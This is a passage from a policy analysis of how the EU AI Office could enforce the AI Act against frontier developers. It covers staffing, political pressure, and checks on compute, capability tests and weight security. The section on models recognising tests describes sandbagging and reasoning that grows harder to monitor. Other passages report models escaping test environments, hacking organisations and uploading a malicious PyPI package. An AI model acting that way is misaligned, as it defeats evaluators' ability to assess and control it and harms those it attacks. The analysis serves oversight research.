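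By autumn 2026 Voss was criticising the Commission's methods as well as its staffing. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, he told a POLITICO podcast that the Commission's way of working does not suit a technology that changes this fast, and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. He also thought von der Leyen's annual State of the Union speech lacked ambition on digital matters, and that the Commission had neglected liability for harm caused by AI.

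Others share Voss's view. In May 2026 he and four MEPs from other political groups, including Benifei, wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to be growing in line with its tasks. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain reached a similar conclusion about the Office's projected staff and budget. Risto Uuk writes the newsletter and heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. He complained in 2025 that hiring took so long that candidates accepted other jobs, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

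A shortage of experts makes the Office's threat of sanctions less credible. Only people who know how developers train and test frontier models can show convincingly that a company's safety work was careless. The Office employs few such people and can't match the pay at AI companies, which employ many. The companies know this, so they can expect the Office to miss subtle breaches and struggle to prove the ones it finds, however determined it is. In the earlier formula, the shortage lowers *p*, the chance of an effective penalty.

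Voss, Uuk and Pour Demain conclude that the Commission should hire more people, not that the Act is unenforceable. This view is in some tension with the demand for early action. Pour Demain considers the Office's planned resources inadequate, yet it signed the November letter asking for the full range of sanctions. If the Office is too weak to win a contested case, fining a developer soon risks the defeat that the Commission's defenders fear. Pour Demain's position makes most sense if the Office starts with cases that need little expertise, such as a refusal to hand over documents, while it hires more staff.

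Touzet accepts that the Office's resources are limited, and concludes that it should concentrate them on the handful of developers with the most capable models. Because there are so few of these developers, each faces a real chance of close attention. The Office can also call on outside experts, including specialised AI safety firms.

Outside experts solve only part of the problem, though. Christoph thinks few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Those who are qualified still need access, and The Next Web reports that the Office and its external evaluators have struggled to get it for some models, including Mythos. The reply is most convincing when a developer fails to provide documents or answer requests, and least convincing when a developer tests its model badly and writes a reassuring report.

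People who agree that the Office is short of staff still disagree about what it should drop. Voss told Bertuzzi he hoped the Office would follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms and not waste energy on "niche concerns". Touzet, by contrast, advises it to focus on the most capable models. Developers can't be sure whose advice the Office will follow.

### Politics decides

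The AI Office cannot fine a company without the Commission's approval, even if it has excellent staff and a strong case. Some observers doubt that the Commission would approve a fine against an American company.

The US government has two main objections to the EU's digital rules. First, it regards the fines as a way of taking money from successful American companies. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 had "overseas extortion" in its title. In July 2026, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Second, the US government argues that regulation slows innovation. It resists international rules on AI for this reason, and Trump has dismissed the idea that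 AI threatens human existence as a "hoax", according to Uuk.

The commercial complaint has some basis. Most of the companies large enough to face these fines are American, and Europe has few frontier developers of its own. The EU can answer that the same rules apply to Mistral, and that anyone who sells in Europe has to follow European law.

Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Bertuzzi that the "danger" is that Washington treats enforcement "as an attack on US commercial interests", as it did with the Google fine. His prediction is about Washington's reaction and leaves open whether the Commission would back down. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times come closer to answering that question, drawing on more than 20 interviews. By their account, which Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by September 2026 whether to step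 up regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. They also found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the implementation of the AI Act.

The political scientists R. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone have shown how such restraint can arise. In *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2023), they study why the Commission brought far fewer legal actions against member states for breaking EU law after 2004. They argue that the Commission's leaders replaced enforcement with dialogue because they needed the same governments to support their policy proposals. Companies, unlike member states, have no vote in the EU's institutions. But the Commission now wants a global agreement on AI and needs the US government's support for it, which gives it a similar motive to avoid a quarrel.

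The political argument is that the commissioners who decide on a fine are also responsible for trade and economic growth. Fining an American developer would bring immediate, visible harm, such as new tariffs, while the benefit, somewhat safer AI, would be uncertain and might never be visible. The commissioners can avoid that harm without announcing anything, by agreeing to another round of dialogue. So, on this view, the Commission will keep finding reasons not to fine American companies, and the companies will come to rely on that.

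Some people think restraint is the right policy. In July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, including rules on general-purpose models. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, had called for a pause a few weeks earlier. In October 2026 a group of European entrepreneurs and scientists made "Simplification over Suffocation" the first of five priorities in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution*.

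These appeals call for lighter or later rules, not for sparing an American company that has broken the law. But the same concerns could also support restraint in sanctions. European companies rely on American models, so an order to withdraw one would hurt them directly. Retaliation could fall on carmakers or farmers who have nothing to do with AI. On this view, the Commission would be serving Europe's interests sensibly if it settled for a promise of better security.

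Critics of the Commission see European industry's influence as part of the problem. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reports that when the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens' supervisory board, as its envoy for industrial AI, they objected that he came from the lobby that had weakened the AI Act. This lobby would not necessarily want to protect OpenAI or Anthropic. A European manufacturer may want fewer rules for its own products and still be glad if the Commission makes American developers document their models properly.

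Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's office, opposes giving way. In *Don't abandon our values*, he wants Europe's next chapter to be "defined by purpose, not pressure". His appeal for courage doesn't show that the Commission is courageous. The Google fine is better evidence, because the Commission announced it even though Trump's reaction was easy to predict. Virkkunen has also said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules.

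Politics can also push the Commission towards enforcement. Voss, a member of von der Leyen's own party, attacks her for doing too little, and another serious AI incident in Europe would make inaction harder to defend. Uuk notes that the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026, helped by voters' worries about AI and data centres. The Commission hopes that this will make Washington easier to deal with. The EU should also expect more threats if it drops a case because of one.

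### The facts in dispute

The four camps differ partly in temperament, but much of their disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

1. Does the Office have enough capable people to build a case against a frontier developer? Voss and Uuk doubt it. Touzet's answer is that it should concentrate on a few companies.

2. Can the Office check what developers tell it? The Commission's preference for dialogue is much easier to defend if officials can catch a false or careless answer.

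3. Will the commissioners approve a sanction against an American company while Washington is threatening to retaliate? If they won't, hiring more evaluators will do little for credibility.

4. How far does the law reach? The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. Chinese developers pose a different difficulty, because many of them publish their weights, and the Commission can't recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

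5. Does the penalty cost more than the company gains by breaking the rules? People on all sides tend to assume that a fine would hurt, but a developer might earn more than that from an early release.

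## Staff, money and technical expertise

After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied in June 2026 that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

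### How many people supervise models

By the end of July, the press had published several staffing figures. The Next Web gave 36 for the AI safety unit, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave 71 for two units combined, with about 40 posts still to fill. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people. In December 2025, the Commission had told member states that it needed 53 more posts, in a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

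Most of these numbers are compatible, because they count different things:

| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | Everyone in the AI Office, June 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| More than 40 | The AI safety unit, June 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | The AI safety unit, July 2026 | The Next Web |
| 71 | The AI safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit, July 2026 | Politis |
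| About 40 | Posts to fill in those two units during 2027 | Politis |
| 38 | Additional people announced in July 2026 | McNeil |
| 53 | Full-time posts that the Commission wanted for its new tasks under the Digital Omnibus | Council of the EU |

About half of the Office therefore does supervisory work. The other 70 or so people, mostly in the research and innovation units, would have little to do with a case against OpenAI.

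The 71 supervisors don't all work on models either. Some 30 to 35 belong to the Regulation and Compliance unit, which deals with the AI Act as a whole. This unit also contributes to investigations and sanctions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), so its lawyers would probably help with any fine. But the people who can judge a developer's safety tests are mostly in the AI safety unit. Departures might explain the gap between "over 40" and 36, or Virkkunen may have included people on loan or in training. According to Uuk, the New York Times put the unit at about 40 in September, which is a reasonable estimate.

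The 38 additional people had almost certainly not been hired yet. In its presentation to member states, the Commission said it could fill 15 of the 53 posts by moving existing staff, which leaves 38. It has since advertised contract positions in the two supervisory units and expects about 40 to become available during 2027. McNeil wrote that the 38 "will begin monitoring AI companies", but most of them probably won't arrive until the Office has had its powers for many months.

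The Commission asked for the 53 new posts to supervise the AI systems that the Omnibus assigns to the Office, such as a developer's own chatbot. The work also includes a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The Commission estimated that national authorities would need 117 posts to supervise the same systems. It plans to do the job with fewer than half as many, so it is unlikely to have staff to spare for supervising models. Some of the work will overlap, since an engineer who has examined a company's chatbot knows something about the model underneath. But it would be wrong to count the 38 as additions to the 40 people in the AI safety unit. Nair (2026) reports in *The Enforcement Desk* that some of the recruits will be lawyers, paralegals and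 operations staff.

The Commission has done fairly well against its first staffing promises for the AI Office. Euronews (2024) reported that in early 2024 the Commission told member states the Office would need about 100 people, 80 of them from outside the Commission. By May the number had risen to more than 140. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* broke this down into 60 existing Commission staff and 80 recruits, whom the Commission hoped to have by the end of 2025. It met that target around six months late.

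However, the Commission chose that number before it took on the Omnibus tasks. It also missed a later target. In autumn 2025 the Office planned to add 35 people to its staff of about 125 by the end of the year, according to Transformer. That would have made about 160, but the following June Virkkunen reported only "more than 140".

### Why hiring is hard

Pay is the obvious problem. Transformer found Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year before tax. Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in this one. András Baneth, a consultant who studies EU staffing, blames rigid pay scales, which leave managers little room to make a better offer.

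Pay can't fully explain the Office's staffing problems. Simon Möller left Google for the AI safety unit, Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. Such recruits presumably care about the work. But at least two members of the Office left for the British institute in 2025. The institute pays more than the usual British civil service rates, but it can't match OpenAI. Since the Office has lost staff to another government, some of its problems must be of the EU's own making.

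Commission staff must be EU citizens, which rules out most American, British, Chinese and Indian specialists. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is "very small", and that many of these people move to the United States or to European centres such as London and Paris. The British institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. The EU's staff rules allow exceptions, so the Commission could recruit more widely without new legislation.

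The Commission also wants its staff balanced across the EU's 27 member states. Baneth doubts that there is a strict rule and thinks it is more of an unspoken political wish. This hardly matters in a large department, but in a unit of 40 an even balance would mean only one or two people from each country. A manager who needs a biosecurity expert might then have to justify hiring a third German.

The AI Office has already lost candidates because it recruits slowly. Slow recruitment hurts the Office more than it would hurt a department that hires economists, because few people can evaluate frontier models and what they know goes out of date quickly.

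The most senior posts took longest to fill. The Office began work in June 2024 but had no head for its AI safety unit until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy, which is useful for taking a case through the Commission but doesn't replace a scientist's judgement.

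That judgement is supposed to come from the lead scientific adviser, who guides the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models. Applications closed in December 2024. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission had received dozens but had still not filled the post five months later. The post was still empty when Delescluse arrived. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a University of Oxford professor who works on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as its designers intended.

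The Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser when the duties for model providers began in August 2025. Its specialists could still read reports and question developers, but it had no senior scientist to meet a company's chief scientist as an equal or to advise a commissioner on whether to trust a worrying evaluation.

### How many would be enough

The two best-known staffing targets come from Pour Demain and Voss. Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Eight think tanks made the same demand in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Voss wanted more than 200 people across both supervisory units, which together cover the whole AI Act. By July 2026 the units had about a third of that number.

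Voss based his target of 200 staff mainly on a comparison with the DSA, for which Virkkunen had promised 200 people. He thought the AI Act deserved "the same ambition". This is a fair political argument, but it doesn't establish what work 200 people would do.

A rough calculation helps test whether 160 is plausible. Suppose that 11 companies develop the most advanced models: the seven American and three Chinese providers named earlier, plus Mistral. The Office watches for the four main types of systemic risk, from weapons of mass destruction to harmful manipulation. Suppose also that each contested case needs eight people, including lawyers, technical experts and case managers.

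| Work | Lean team | Fuller team |
|---|---|---|
| Following 11 developers | 33 (three people each) | 55 (five people each) |
| Testing for four types of risk | 20 (five people each) | 40 (ten people each) |
| Contested cases | 16 (two cases) | 40 (five cases) |
| Copyright and training summaries, smaller providers | 10 | 10 |
| Management, guidance and secure computing | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 94 | 160 |

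The inputs are guesses, and different guesses would give a different total. A target of 160 staff assumes that the Office would do much of its own testing and fight about five cases at once. Five cases isn't an absurd assumption, given how many the Commission soon opened under the DSA. An Office that leaves most testing to contractors and rarely has more than two disputes could manage with around 90 staff, which is still more than twice the size of the present AI safety unit and more than both supervisory units together.

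On current plans, the Office looks unable to reach the target of 160 staff by 2030. In December 2024 Voss counted about 30 people working specifically on the AI Act. If his count is comparable with the 71 of July 2026, the Office has been adding about 26 people a year. To reach 160, it would have to keep up that pace until the beginning of 2030 and assign every new recruit to work on models, but the next 38 posts are mostly for other tasks.

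Employing 160 people would cost €32 million a year, at €200,000 each including offices and support, which is modest by the standards of the companies involved. A maximum fine on Alphabet would be more than 250 times that amount, but the Office can't plan its budget around fines it may never impose.

The AI Office is funded from existing programmes. When the Commission set it up, it told worried governments, among them Denmark, Finland and Sweden, that the EU's budget plan for 2021 to 2027 contained no additional financing for the Office. The Commission proposed to pay for the new Omnibus posts out of the Digital Europe Programme, which also funds computing centres and digital skills. The DSA's arrangement is better because the largest platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no such fee. Hiring more supervisors therefore leaves less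 money for other uses, and those who lose funding will object.

### Other public bodies

Critics of the AI Office compare it with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. If most of the 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit are technical, the EU has between 20 and 40 technical staff, and the UK has at least twice as many.

The comparison favours the British institute in one respect, because it had no law to enforce. Its staff could spend their time on research and testing, without having to answer complaints, hear a company's defence or prepare a decision that could withstand a court challenge. The Office has well over 100 responsibilities, by Transformer's count, so it needs more people than a testing institute does to test equally well.

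The British institute also has more money. It started with £100 million, more than twice the Office's €46.5 million, according to figures Transformer took from the Centre for Future Generations. This ratio is only a rough guide, because start-up funding is not the same as an annual budget.

The US government has far less capacity than either. Its testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials say its staff now report informally to a White House office.

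The AI Office therefore isn't especially weak for a public body, and the British institute is the exception. But in a dispute with a developer such as OpenAI, the Office has to be strong enough to deal with the company's engineers and lawyers, however few people the Commerce Department employs. Given the state of the American centre, the Office also can't count on independent test results from the country where most frontier developers are based.

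The Commission's DSA team is the closest match to the AI Office in function, since it supervises large foreign companies and can propose fines. *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*, a parliamentary question by Steger and Khan (2025), reports that the team had 100 people in 2024 and 150 by January 2025, and that the Commission planned to reach 200 by the end of that year. The two MEPs disapproved of the expansion, but it shows that the Commission can enlarge an enforcement team quickly when its leaders make this a priority. The AI Office would find it harder to grow as fast. Lawfare notes that the DSA team could draw on years of experience in competition law. The AI Office has no similar source of expertise within the Commission, where no other department has spent years investigating whether a model might help someone make a pathogen.

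### Borrowed expertise

The Office can draw on outside experts, most visibly the 60 members of the Scientific Panel. The panel has existed in law since 2 August 2025, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted at the time that its work faced a delay. According to Politis, it had only "recently" held its first meeting by the end of July 2026. The Office therefore had to manage without the panel for most of the year in which companies had duties but faced no fines.

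The panel's sixty experts may outnumber the AI safety unit, but they have other jobs. If each gave the panel ten days a year, they would provide 600 working days, about as much as three full-time officials. The panel is more useful for filling particular gaps in expertise. For example, the Office may need a virologist for a week to check a developer's claim that its model gives no real help with making a virus, but employing one all year would be wasteful.

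Contractors can do more of the routine testing. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help assessing systemic risks, with a total budget of €9 million, according to WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. If a specialist costs €250,000 a year, that pays for 36 people for one year, or 12 for three years, before any spending on computing. This is a significant addition to a unit of 40. The contractor can also hire non-Europeans and pay market salaries, which avoids two of the Office's worst recruitment problems.

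Hiring outside evaluators doesn't remove the need for capable officials, who must know which tests to order, notice when a contractor has chosen an easy one, and decide whether the results amount to a breach. If the company appeals, the Commission must defend that decision itself. There are also few evaluators, and the best firms want business from the developers too, so the Commission's rules on conflicts of interest will exclude some of them when it needs them.

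Other EU bodies can help with parts of the job. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, which the Office had struggled to get. But ENISA's expertise covers only cybersecurity, which is one of the four main risks and the one the AI safety unit's own staff seem to know best.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, is a less specialised source of help. It hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which provides technical support for DSA cases and takes part in the AI Board. Its researchers know how to investigate a recommendation algorithm, and some of that knowledge applies to language models. Lending them to the AI Office would leave fewer people for DSA work.

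Foreign institutes might share methods with the AI Office through an international network for AI evaluation, which includes the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, among others. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises a proposal by an analyst named Farrell to combine British-style technical expertise with the EU's legal power, partly through the Scientific Panel and third-party evaluations. This is sensible, since the British have the larger technical team and the EU has the right to demand answers. But the British institute relies on developers' goodwill for much of its access, so it may not want to supply evidence for fining them.

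These arrangements make the Office stronger than one would expect from its headcount. They help most with planned work, such as a yearly test of each leading model. In an emergency, the Office would depend on whoever was available.

### Is a small team enough for a few dozen companies?

The AI Office supervises few providers. By mid-September 2025, only 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, and only about a dozen companies worldwide develop the most advanced models. The AI safety unit has 40 people, or three or four for each of these developers. That is a much higher ratio than at a national data protection authority, which may have to deal with every shop and hospital in the country.

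The law also leaves much of the work, including the testing, to the companies. An official can read a safety report much faster than a company can write one, and can send similar questions to ten companies at once.

But the number of companies is a poor measure of the workload. Eleven developers and four types of risk mean 44 separate safety assessments for each generation of models, more than one for every person in the AI safety unit. A new generation may arrive within months. If the earlier guess of eight people is right, a single contested case could occupy a fifth of the unit for years.

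A developer's chance of punishment also depends on how many others are breaking the rules. Suppose the Office can handle two contested cases at a time. If one developer skips its biological tests and the Office finds out, that developer will almost certainly face a case. If eight skip them, at most two can face a case soon. In the formula from the first section, *p* falls because the Office lacks the staff to bring more cases, even though its powers and evidence are the same.

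So a small team can be enough while nearly every developer complies, which supports the Commission's preference for dialogue with cooperative companies. A small team offers much less protection if competition pushes several developers to skip the same requirement. A company that sees its rivals release models early will be tempted to follow, and each company becomes less likely to be sanctioned as more of them do so.

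The Office could improve these odds by announcing in advance which breaches it will pursue first. If every developer knows that refusals to hand over documents will be pursued first, none will want to be the first to refuse. The Office could also bring one strong case and use the result against the other developers, who would then have less to dispute.

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic said that its own models had broken into three organisations during testing. The Commission gained its enforcement powers that same weekend, when the new posts had been advertised but not yet filled.

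## Finding out and checking what a developer has done

Most of what the AI Office knows about a frontier developer comes from that developer. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, publicly disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. If they had kept quiet, the Office might have heard from a victim, or might never have learned who was responsible.

Providers have to supply information to the Office, so getting it is easier than verifying it. To verify it, the Office needs evidence that the provider didn't write and couldn't easily have altered, such as the Office's own test results or an engineer's testimony. Suppose the fictional company Larkfield tells the Office in a letter that only 20 people can copy its weights. The letter is some evidence, since Larkfield risks a fine if the claim is false, but a careless company could send the same letter.

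*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of AI developers into four levels by how much the auditors take on trust. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest can rule out any significant deception. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. So nobody can certify that a frontier developer is honest on every important point. But an enforcer can fine a company without that assurance, as long as it can prove a single breach.

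### What the Office receives

Providers must publish a training summary, report serious incidents and notify the Commission when a model passes the threshold of 10^25 training operations. Those that signed the Code of Practice also send the Office a report on each model and a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

| What the Office receives | What it can check without the provider | What it has to take on trust |
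|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model above the threshold | A rough estimate from public facts | The exact figure, and the silence of developers that don't notify |
| Safety framework | Whether the text covers what the Code asks for | Whether staff follow it |
| Model report | Some test results, by repeating the tests on the released model | Tests on internal versions, and tests that the report leaves out |
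| Serious incident report | The damage outside the company | The cause inside the company, and incidents that nobody reports |
| Training summary | Whether it is public and follows the template | Whether it is complete |

Outsiders can assess a developer's safety framework by reading it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, from how they identify risks to who is responsible for managing them. Such a study can expose vague promises, but a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

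Incidents often leave traces that outsiders can see but not explain. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anyone could have found the package, but connecting it to Mythos probably required Anthropic's logs.

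### Checking a figure for training compute

Suppose Larkfield releases a second model and says that training it took 8.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. The Office can recalculate the figure from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × training time.

Larkfield trained its model on 10,000 chips for 25 days. Each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, so the training used 8.6 × 10^24 operations. Four more days would have taken the model over the threshold. An outsider might know roughly how many chips Larkfield owns, but not how long it used them for this model.

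The Office can also calculate the figure from the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Training a model of conventional design takes about six operations per weight for each token (a small piece of text) that it processes. A model with 180 billion weights and 8 trillion tokens of training text would also need about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. The two calculations use different records, so Larkfield would have to falsify both sets consistently.

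The Office would need the training logs, records of which chips worked on which project, and a description of the model's design. It can demand all of these in writing under Article 91, without access to the model. Bills from a cloud company would be better evidence than Larkfield's own logs. But Article 91 lets the Commission question only the model's provider, and a developer with its own data centres has no such bills. Larkfield could also leave out part of the training, which neither calculation would reveal.

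This is the easiest of the three claims to check, and probably the least important. The leading developers are unlikely to deny that their best models are above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

### Checking a dangerous-capability test

Suppose Larkfield reports that its main model gives an amateur no real help in making a biological weapon. To confirm this, the Office would need the test questions, the complete transcripts and the scoring rules, and would need to know which version of the model Larkfield tested. An independent team should then repeat the test.

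Scoring rules can greatly change a test's result. Martino Lena reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that when OpenAI tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. If a model completed 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, failed 30 and refused 50, it would score 70% by OpenAI's rule. A company that counted refusals as failures could report 20% from the same transcripts.

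Testers also need to make enough attempts to detect rare successes. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts, a tester who tries 50 times has a 60% chance of seeing no success. It takes about 300 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. A tester who uses the ordinary commercial service may reach its usage limits first, and its safeguards can hide the model's capabilities.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three levels:

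- Black-box access: evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. They get little other information. This might be enough for a minor update.
- Grey-box access: they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information about it. This suits a model with a significant jump in capability.
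- White-box access: they can examine everything inside the model, retrain it for their tests and get comprehensive information. This suits the largest jumps, or cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

The Code requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the different standards the Code mentions. To check Larkfield's claim, the Office would want at least a version of the model with its refusals removed, which even black-box access can include. Retraining the model on biology, as a determined attacker might do with stolen weights, requires white-box access.

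Companies have reasons to resist. The probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, would deal with most of these risks. Evaluators can also study a model's internal workings through a controlled interface, without receiving a copy of the weights.

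Evaluators often lack time as much as access. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, but this is of little use without enough time for testing.

### Checking the security of the weights

No test of the model's answers will confirm Larkfield's claim that only 20 people can copy the weights. To check it, the Office would need the list of accounts with permission to copy them, the logs of past copying, and an attempt by outside specialists to copy the weights from an ordinary employee's account. It would also want to see the hardware and talk to the engineers who run it.

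The Commission can't compel interviews or enter a building in a case about a model, so it couldn't check part of Larkfield's claim. Brundage and colleagues say auditors need staff interviews, among other things. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

The specialists could disprove the claim much more easily than they could prove it. If they copy the weights from an ordinary account, Larkfield's letter is false, but if they fail, they have shown only that they didn't find a way in the time they had.

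### When a model recognises the test

All this assumes the model behaves normally during the test. Apollo Research warns that recent models have shown awareness of being evaluated, and have even put it into words. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code addresses such deception and expects developers to leave a safety margin for uncertain results.

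A clean test result is less informative if dangerous models can recognise the test and hide what they can do. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and they have a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. If half of all dangerous models recognise the test and hide what they can do, the test catches only 45% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 12%. If all of them do so, the chance stays at 20% after a pass.

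A capability test that finds a dangerous ability keeps most of its value as evidence, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. The Office can therefore still use such results to build a case. But it will miss more breaches, and developers can in good faith present clean results that show very little. Tests of how a model behaves are weaker evidence, whether the result is good or bad. If a model attacks a computer during a test, its developer can argue that the model treated the test as a game.

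Evaluators can sometimes detect sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming harder. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI reported it could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less reliably and released the model anyway. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would accept no further loss of reliability. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked about such reports. In an October interview, reported in InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), Virkkunen said that some models were so powerful that they were getting harder to evaluate, and that testing them properly took highly qualified people and enough time.

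White-box access may help, since signs of deception could appear inside the model even if they don't appear in its answers. Evaluators can also study what the model does in real work at the company, where it is less likely to detect a test. Normally, only people inside the company can see the logs of that work.

### The dispute over Mythos

The Commission's effort to get access to Mythos shows how slowly voluntary access can come. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 as better than humans at finding and exploiting security flaws, and at first let only selected organisations use it, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The main events followed over five months:

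- May: 30 MEPs from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Late in the month, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to seek information and ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).
- 1 June: Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA join Project Glasswing.
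- June: the two sides negotiated over secure access. Meanwhile, a US export order forced Anthropic to switch off its newest version, Mythos 5, worldwide. Washington lifted the order on 30 June.
- 2 August: the Commission gained the power to demand access to models.
- 10 September: the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it.

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is more limited than the headlines suggested. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the agency may use the model only for defensive purposes and didn't get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is testing. The configuration matters because different safeguards can produce different test results.

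Anthropic looks slow compared with OpenAI. In the spring, while Anthropic was under pressure over Mythos, OpenAI offered the Commission access to an earlier model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In September, ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

But Anthropic caused only part of the delay. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported in June that the EU still had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards. A source in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said much the same. The Commission could hardly have fined Anthropic for withholding a dangerous model while the EU had nowhere secure to run it. A secure testing platform, which the Commission is developing with ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, should be ready by the end of 2026.

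The American export order points to a more lasting problem, which is that the US government could forbid a company to give foreigners access that the Commission demands. The company would then have to disobey one of them. The Commission could still fine it for refusing access, but would find it hard to argue that the company had refused freely.

The Next Web calls ENISA's access one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was meant to create, and attributes it to Article 55. That seems wrong. The power to evaluate models comes from Article 92 and belongs to the Commission, which hasn't said that it used this power. ENISA got access through Anthropic's own partner programme. Its tests may help to protect European computers, but they don't show the AI Office whether Anthropic tested Mythos properly for biological risks or guards the model's weights well.

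### Evaluators inside the company

Since the summer, much of the discussion has turned to embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. A company can prepare for a one-week test, but it would struggle to fake its normal working practices for months.

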